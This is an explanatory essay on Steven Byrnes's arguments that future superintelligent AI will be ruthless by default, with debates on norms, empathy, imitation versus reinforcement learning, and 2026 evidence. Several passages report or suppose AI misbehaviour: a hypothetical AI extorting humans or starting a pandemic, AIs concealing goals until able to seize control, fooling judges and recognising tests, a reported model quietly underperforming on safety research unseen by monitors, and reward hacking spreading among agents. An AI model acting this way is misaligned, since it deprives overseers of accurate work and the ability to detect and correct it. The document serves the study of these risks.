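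He thinks it is extremely hard to get anything done this way. The prediction market Polymarket, for example, has a neat system on a blockchain, but it runs into trouble whenever someone has to decide what happened in the real world. Running a whole country this way would be hopeless. A burglar alarm is useful only if the installer is honest, and the installer's good reputation helps only if the people who vouch for it are honest too. The people with access to weapons could agree to set their own taxes to zero.

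Byrnes thinks checks and balances are not enough to take care of this, because giving a good constitution to a deeply corrupt society doesn't turn it into Switzerland. He also mentions a former boss, whom he describes as a high-functioning sociopath and who is now head of research at a major American university. He thinks good-enough institutions work because almost everyone, roughly 99% of people by his estimate, wants to follow and enforce norms for their own sake.

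Suppose a thief needs three officials to cooperate, and each official's honesty is independent of the others'. If 1% of officials are corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If half are corrupt, the chance is one in eight. If no official is intrinsically honest, all three will help whenever they benefit, and adding more officials of the same kind gives no extra protection. The threat of punishment might still stop them, but the people who punish them would have the same motives.

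Assuming independence is optimistic even for people, because corrupt officials appoint their friends and one blackmailer can threaten several people. It would be even less realistic for AIs. If an AI system has a 1% chance of being corrupt, three identical copies may well all be corrupt together, which would make the risk of all three being corrupt close to 1% instead of one in a million.

Byrnes's 99% also doesn't mean that 99% of officials will be honest. He gets the figure by excluding sociopaths and similar people, but someone who cares about norms may follow those of a corrupt police force as readily as those of an honest one. Approval Reward makes any norm easier to maintain, but a society still has to arrive at good ones, which Byrnes says is a long and difficult process.

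It is also harder to explain why people punish others than why they behave well themselves. A reader pointed out to Byrnes that if people admire honesty, being honest will earn their approval. But punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Before anyone had punished anyone, onlookers would have had no reason to see it that way.

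Byrnes suggested that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that someone who is angry at another person probably dislikes what that person is doing.

Once people understand anger this way, they can use it to win approval. If Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans, Carol can show that she loves them too by being unpleasant to Ella for wearing skinny ones. This would explain why people punish even harmless violations such as bad fashion, which had particularly puzzled the reader. The reader found the model plausible, but Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail how someone's brain comes to treat a sister as an enemy.

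Other researchers explain punishment more directly. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms with which people learn norms, follow them and punish violators. If evolution supplied this whole system, people wouldn't need to learn what anger means before punishing a liar. But Heyes objects to explanations that rely on inherited mechanisms of this kind, and Byrnes's explanation relies on fewer of them.

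Byrnes took much of his argument about institutions, some of it nearly word for word, from an online debate he had in December 2024. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, had proposed giving AI agents legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. He argued that rights would let an AI openly pursue goals its owners dislike, which it would otherwise have to hide. Barnett imagined an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it steals, people may switch it off and it will get no more paperclips, so it would do better to trade for them.

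Byrnes replied that we could also stop burglars from sneaking around by giving them our money. He argued that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for a sneaky way to get it. Barnett pointed out that people also want different things and mostly live together peacefully. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because they fail to strike a bargain, not just because their values differ.

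Byrnes then imagined an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the humans who were mismanaging their side of a contract. If it starts one, it has a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it would then lose everything, it would end up on average with 60% of twice its wealth, or 1.2 times what it has now. In theory, both sides would do better to make a deal in which humans pay the AI not to start a pandemic. Byrnes calls this extortion and points out that the AI could demand far more five minutes later.

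With these numbers, the law would deter the AI if its chance of getting caught were more than 50%. Barnett's proposal therefore depends on reliable enforcers.

The two also disagree about why people rarely scheme. Barnett's explanation is that scheming rarely works, and he thinks it spreads when it does. His example is students who cheat with ChatGPT, and he expects schools to respond by changing how they set work. Byrnes thinks most people never seriously consider scheming. He doubts that Barnett has spent months studying how to get away with theft, as Barnett has with economics and AI, and so doubts that Barnett can know how rarely theft succeeds.

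The students are some evidence for Barnett, since many of them cheated once it became easy. But students care a lot about what other students think. If their friends don't mind cheating, Byrnes's theory also predicts that they will cheat.

Byrnes expects that no AGI will care about norms for their own sake unless someone finds a way to make it do so. While humans still run the courts and the police, we would keep some of the protection we have now. But if AGIs that don't care about norms became numerous and powerful, we would need rules that hold even when the enforcers want to break them. He thinks humans have no realistic hope of inventing such rules, though superintelligences might manage it among themselves. He also says that if almost all AGIs did care about norms, the pessimists would be wrong to picture a world in which nobody can trust anyone.

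### Other people as machinery

Most people think it is strange to treat others as mere resources, the way they would treat a car engine. Byrnes lists this as the sixth intuition in his December post, but gives the argument in his earlier post *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025). There he tries to show how the world looks to someone with no social drives.

Suppose this person sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue, and learns that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts about the world give the person no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself. They might feel sorry for him because he looks sad, or decide that only losers buy ice cream there. Byrnes says they get some "ought" along with the "is" because they have social drives.

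Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels would only give the observer more facts. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want and still kill them. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others have sometimes only taught them to fake caring better.

He uses this argument against a view he attributes to Barnett, that an agent which benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. A smart agent can tell these situations apart, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate in the 5%.

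Barnett thinks that people who learn that hurting others rarely benefits them come to see it as morally wrong, so they don't start doing it as soon as it would benefit them. Byrnes replied that people also learn to wear comfortable shoes and use bookmarks, but they don't treat these habits as moral rules and drop them as soon as they stop being useful. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral principles, and suggested that these are the ones people learn in moral terms, perhaps because others find it easier to trust someone with real scruples. If so, an AI might acquire scruples too, but only if moral teaching affects it as it affects people.

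The reader who had angrily objected to Byrnes's starting question also doubted that an AI could understand people this well without caring about them. After Byrnes explained that he was worried about RL agents, not LLMs, the reader accepted the worry as plausible. But the reader still objected that Byrnes treats a theory as the baseline and our only example of human-level intelligence as the anomaly.

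In his reply, Byrnes pointed to sociopaths and to ordinary people's cruelty towards their enemies. People tortured heretics, for example, because they knew that heretics had feelings.

Cruelty to enemies is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rival theory, which Beren Millidge proposed in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), also predicts it. A brain can't try out every situation, so it learns to guess how rewarding each one will be, and makes similar guesses about similar situations. Because "you get a hug" is a bit like "I get a hug", it may give me some of the same good feeling.

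On this view, evolution didn't have to add basic empathy, but it often reduced empathy towards rivals and outsiders. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* similarly proposes that humans model themselves with the same circuits that evolved to model other apes, so by default we feel empathy for anyone we see as similar to ourselves.

Byrnes has a better argument against this in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu might expect to love feta too, but will find out at the first bite. Similarly, eating tofu fills me up but watching Ahmed eat it doesn't, so a brain that confused the two would soon learn to tell them apart. Byrnes accepts that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged because of such confusion, but he thinks the effect would disappear unless evolution had added something to preserve it.

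One commenter thought empathy might instead come from simulation. Our brains are very good at simulating a human, so the easiest way to predict people is to imagine being them, which makes us feel some of what they feel. Another commenter replied that after making a last-minute comeback in a game, they imagine their opponent's dismay and chuckle. Byrnes agrees that people simulate others by default, but denies that this alone makes them kind. An AI might also have less use for this shortcut, since its mind might not work much like a human one.

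Sociopaths support Byrnes's argument better than cruelty to enemies does, because their lack of compassion isn't limited to enemies. Their example suggests that an AI might also learn to manipulate people without learning to care about them.

But sociopaths have human brains, so their existence doesn't show how likely this is in a machine. The reader's argument has the same weakness. All humans share one evolutionary history, so together they are only one example of how a general intelligence can arise. To say more about a particular AI, we need to know where its motives would come from, especially whether it would learn them by imitating people or from a reward function that programmers wrote.

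## Whether future AI will have anything like Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes considers three ways people might build AGI and gives a different answer for each.

If AGI is built from LLMs, it might pick up something like Approval Reward from humans. LLMs learn largely by imitating people, and people care about approval, so LLMs often behave as if they did too. Many pessimists think this behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side. He doesn't expect LLMs to become AGI and thinks "LLM AGI" makes as little sense as a square circle, though he says he may be wrong.

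If AGI is an RL agent, Byrnes expects it to have no Approval Reward unless programmers write one into its reward function. The AI researchers David Silver, Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun also expect AGI to be something like an RL agent, and *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) lists a laboratory for each of them. Byrnes doubts that developers will routinely add Approval Reward. Nobody has worked out all the details of how it works in people, and an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body among other humans. Even if someone solved these problems, competition might discourage companies from using the solution.

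AGI might also resemble an ideal utility maximizer, like the agent in MIRI's button puzzle. Byrnes doesn't think Approval Reward fits that framework at all.

The pessimists can make their case fairly easily if AGI is an RL agent or a utility maximizer, but they have more trouble explaining why it must be one of these when LLMs can already do so much.

### Two sources of ability

In February 2026, Byrnes answered the complaint that pessimists simply assume AI will be ruthless. His post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist.

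Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect of an AI, since almost nothing is a ruthless sociopath. A clod of dirt, for example, isn't one, but it also can't invent a new branch of science. Byrnes thinks there are only two serious candidates for how an AI could do so.

One is consequentialist search, which RL and planning algorithms use. Byrnes says these algorithms turn harmless-sounding goals into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". In a real example from his FAQ, a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default.

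This shows that search finds loopholes, but it is weaker evidence about how a general intelligence would treat people. One commenter observed that the chess computer Deep Blue wouldn't give up a pawn to save humanity, but it wouldn't blackmail its opponent either, because its search covered only moves on the board. Byrnes accepts this, but says such programs are safe only because they can't do much, and that people will eventually build more capable ones.

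The other candidate is imitative learning. An LLM that has learned to predict what a person would write can output that prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He thinks brains can't do it, because predicting what someone will say means predicting sounds, while saying it requires commands to the larynx, and nothing automatically converts one into the other. On his account, people need some reward to copy each other but an LLM doesn't, so it can pick up decent human behavior without the drive that produces it in people.

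Byrnes then argues that ASI will be ruthless by default whichever way AI develops. If LLMs continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually reach ASI with a different design based on search. If someone instead modifies LLMs to get far beyond human knowledge, he thinks this would also require the full power of search. He expects the first scenario.

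The words "by default" matter because Byrnes himself counts human brains as an exception. He thinks there is probably a way to build a kind RL agent, but nobody has found it.

Several readers asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two sources of ability. He mentioned ordinary programming as a third, since Deep Blue relied partly on rules of thumb that people wrote for it, but he doubts that this could produce ASI. He said that if there were another plausible approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about the next few years, but it doesn't do much to rule out a discovery nobody has made yet.

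One commenter suggested that an LLM could think about a problem for a very long time, and its developers could then train the next model on the best and least ruthless of its conclusions. Byrnes replied that some conclusions would be wrong, the next model would be more confident in them, and after many rounds the process would spiral into nonsense. The commenter thought a smarter model might notice its predecessor's mistakes.

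They disagree about how quickly a model can correct itself. In an invented example, if each round adds 10 false beliefs and the model also removes a fifth of its false beliefs each round, the total settles at around 50. If it removes none, the total grows forever. Byrnes thinks a model with nothing outside itself to check against would be too close to removing none.

### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show what he thinks LLMs lack. He imagines putting millions of them in a sealed box with a virtual world, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks LLMs as we know them could not have made as much progress in that time as humans have since 30,000 BC. Humans invented language, science and industry with much the same brains throughout, and nobody supplied them with training data.

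The LLMs could store their discoveries in textbooks and read them when needed, but Byrnes thinks LLMs cope badly with a large body of connected ideas that they have only just read. He compares this to having a series of workers who have never seen linear algebra try to invent it, where each gets one hour and can leave notes for the next. Each worker would need far more than an hour just to get comfortable with the existing concepts, so nobody would ever add to them.

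The LLMs would therefore have to keep updating their weights, the numbers inside a model that hold what it has learned. If they kept every new idea that seemed right, errors would build up, so Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by their results, which he counts as consequentialism. After centuries of this, they would have lost almost everything they had learned from human writing, including their niceness.

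A reader objected that people can invent things, so an LLM that couldn't would just be a bad imitation of a person. Byrnes answered that an LLM can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that turned one into the other. An LLM given the diaries of a thousand students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet.

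The step from learning by results to ruthlessness is a weaker part of the argument. Humans have been in something like this box for thousands of years, learning from results, and they still care about each other. Byrnes can explain this, since babies are born with the same social drives however much the culture has changed. An LLM has no such fixed source of kindness, because its kindness is stored in the weights that would keep changing as it learns. But this also suggests that continuing to teach it to be kind could be a remedy.

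### Keeping a good character

A commenter who thought LLM-based AGI would more likely than not stay nice proposed, as a remedy, that developers continue character training for as long as the model keeps learning. Developers already use this training to teach a model to act on a description of good values. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

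Byrnes replied that character training works because of how people write. In human text, someone who promises to be honest usually tries to be. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had immediately lied, training a model on that promise would teach it to lie. The further a model drifts from human text, the less reason we have to expect character training to work. Developers could instead have a fixed copy of an older model judge the new model's behavior, but he thinks a powerful learner would find ways to fool the judge, and that gentle corrections would eventually fail to keep up with the drift.

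This is a good reason not to rely on character training after a model has drifted a long way, but it doesn't show that the model has to drift that far. Byrnes assumed that self-generated material would grow towards 100% of the training data, while the commenter thought developers could always reserve some of that data for character training. Neither could say exactly how the system would work, and Byrnes admitted that this made the question hard to settle.

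Other critics doubted that people are decent because of a special reward. *On Steven Byrnes' ruthless ASI*, a reply from 20 February 2026, proposes that people mostly avoid scheming because their potential victims are about as capable as they are and would punish them for it. Babies might be born just liking smiles and then learn to make other people visibly happy, and Approval Reward could develop from there.

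If this is right, developers might be able to start with a much simpler drive than the one Byrnes describes. But an ASI would be far more capable than its potential victims, so it would escape the punishment that is supposed to keep people honest.

A commenter on Byrnes's dialogue thought we could make up for this. The commenter argued that people evolved to be good allies because others were good at spotting bad ones, and that developers can watch everything an AI does and look inside it. Byrnes thinks a smart AI would recognise when it was being tested. He also denies that leading a double life is mentally difficult, pointing out that we easily switch between discussing a character in a TV show and the actor who plays them. He says lying exhausts most people because it upsets them.

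He adds in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* that evolution tried many different reward functions, whereas programmers usually write one. They can't copy evolution's method because it would take far too much computation. By one estimate he cites, evolution used about as much as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. Selection could favor a kind AI only if somebody had already built one.

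Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, questions whether AIs need human-like motives to be safe. He finds it plausible that their motives will be quite alien but thinks they could still be safe. For example, an AI might turn down every chance to seize power for reasons that would make no sense to a person. If he is right, an AI could lack Approval Reward without being dangerous. Developers would still need to know that it would turn down a real chance to seize power, which is difficult to test safely.

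### Whether buyers would insist on safety

A reader of the December post argued that whatever replaces LLMs will probably be no scarier than they are, because scary AI doesn't sell and companies want systems they can understand and steer.

Byrnes gave three answers. A dangerous AI would act harmless if it were smart enough, just as people planning a coup stay obedient until they are ready. Even an openly selfish AI could make money, because its owner could press a reward button whenever it did useful work, and this would go well until the AI could seize the button. People also build impressive things without expecting a profit, such as MuZero, an AI that taught itself to play games. This last answer depends on his belief that ASI needs new ideas more than enormous amounts of hardware.

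The reader pointed out that companies are already working hard on reliability, since even a 1% chance of a severe failure would be terrible for business. This didn't reassure Byrnes, who said that if a group is planning a coup against you, you are better off if its members all have dementia. Another commenter added that the market rewards companies for not frightening their customers, but not necessarily for avoiding products that ought to frighten them.

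The reader also hoped that AI developers could learn from other kinds of engineering. Byrnes once worked for a firm that made guidance systems for nuclear weapons, where the engineers understood their system extremely well and knew what it should do in every situation. He can't see how to apply that approach to millions of AGIs running a huge company, when nobody knows what most of them are doing or should be doing.

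His answer about coups is the strongest of the three, but it works only if the AI already has something to hide. Buyers can press companies to fix faults they can see, and some of those fixes might also improve the AI's motives, but buyers couldn't tell whether they had.

### What AI systems did in 2026

LLMs complicate Byrnes's division between imitation and search, because developers now also train them with reinforcement learning (RL). A common method is RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program verifies that its answer is correct. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that imitation still explains far more of what LLMs can do than RL does.

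Imitation teaches a model something with every word, while RL may give it only a pass or a fail after a long attempt. Byrnes suggests that even if RLVR used half the computing power, it might provide only 0.01% of the information. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from about one in 10^100 to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, so imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10.

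One reader replied that some bits of information matter much more than others. A model learns a vast number of facts by imitation, such as which pastry a bakery is famous for, but these don't affect whether it is dangerous. RL might put relatively little information into a model and still have a large effect on its goals. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view. He thinks LLMs are already somewhat ruthless some of the time, and that if so little RL can do this, more RL is a bad sign.

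The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly. Byrnes's account can explain this if RL has added only a little consequentialism so far, but that explanation will become less plausible the longer such agents are both capable and friendly.

AI's recent discoveries are a stronger challenge to his claims about ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and the discovery of mathematical results had sped up somewhat, but that there was no dramatic change for optimizations.

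Then, in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had assumed. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs exponentially many steps as n grows. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

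This is evidence against Byrnes's claim that LLMs struggle to go beyond what people have written, since nobody had written this down. He responded to earlier results of this kind by saying that mathematicians who already know the background can understand an AI's proof quickly, whereas a teenager would need years to learn advanced number theory. The same seems true of 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release. The sealed box would require the AI to build whole new fields and then further fields on top of them.

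But Byrnes may be underestimating how far a model can get with familiar steps. In the comments on his July post, he imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it once in 10^20 attempts, or effectively never. If RL raises this to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. Byrnes says the model hasn't found a new kind of solution, but it can now solve a problem that was previously out of reach, and perhaps many famous problems are like this.

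An AI can also catch its own errors in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. A sealed box of AI mathematicians might therefore avoid the spiral into nonsense. But on Byrnes's view, rewarding them for proofs that pass the check is the kind of training that would gradually make them less nice.

The evidence about motives is harder to interpret. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

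A model that secretly does bad work, and does so more as RL proceeds, sounds like the schemer Byrnes expects. But OpenAI also found that the drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A person who quietly sabotages work they think is wrong is dishonest but not a sociopath. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so we can't tell whether the model had something like scruples or had only learned to talk as if it did.

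Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A ruthless agent would copy a trick that worked, but people who care about fitting in also copy their friends, and Byrnes says Approval Reward makes people adopt bad norms as readily as good ones. Vaid found that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop others from copying it, which is odd if the agents were only calculating what would earn reward. Perhaps they were just continuing the pattern in front of them, as a system that learned by imitation might, without wanting approval or reward.

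A clearer test would be whether a model harms someone when it expects to gain and is sure nobody will find out. Researchers would have to convince the model of this, but models are increasingly good at recognising tests.

Byrnes has said what would surprise him. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained an AI by RL alone, with no imitation, and the AI wasn't psychopathic. He would probably feel confused if an LLM still behaved well after so much RL that its written reasoning was unreadable in any language. And he might feel confused if RL produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching, such as one in 10^100, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers. The 3-SAT algorithm might be such a result, but someone would have to estimate how likely the model was, before RL, to discover it.
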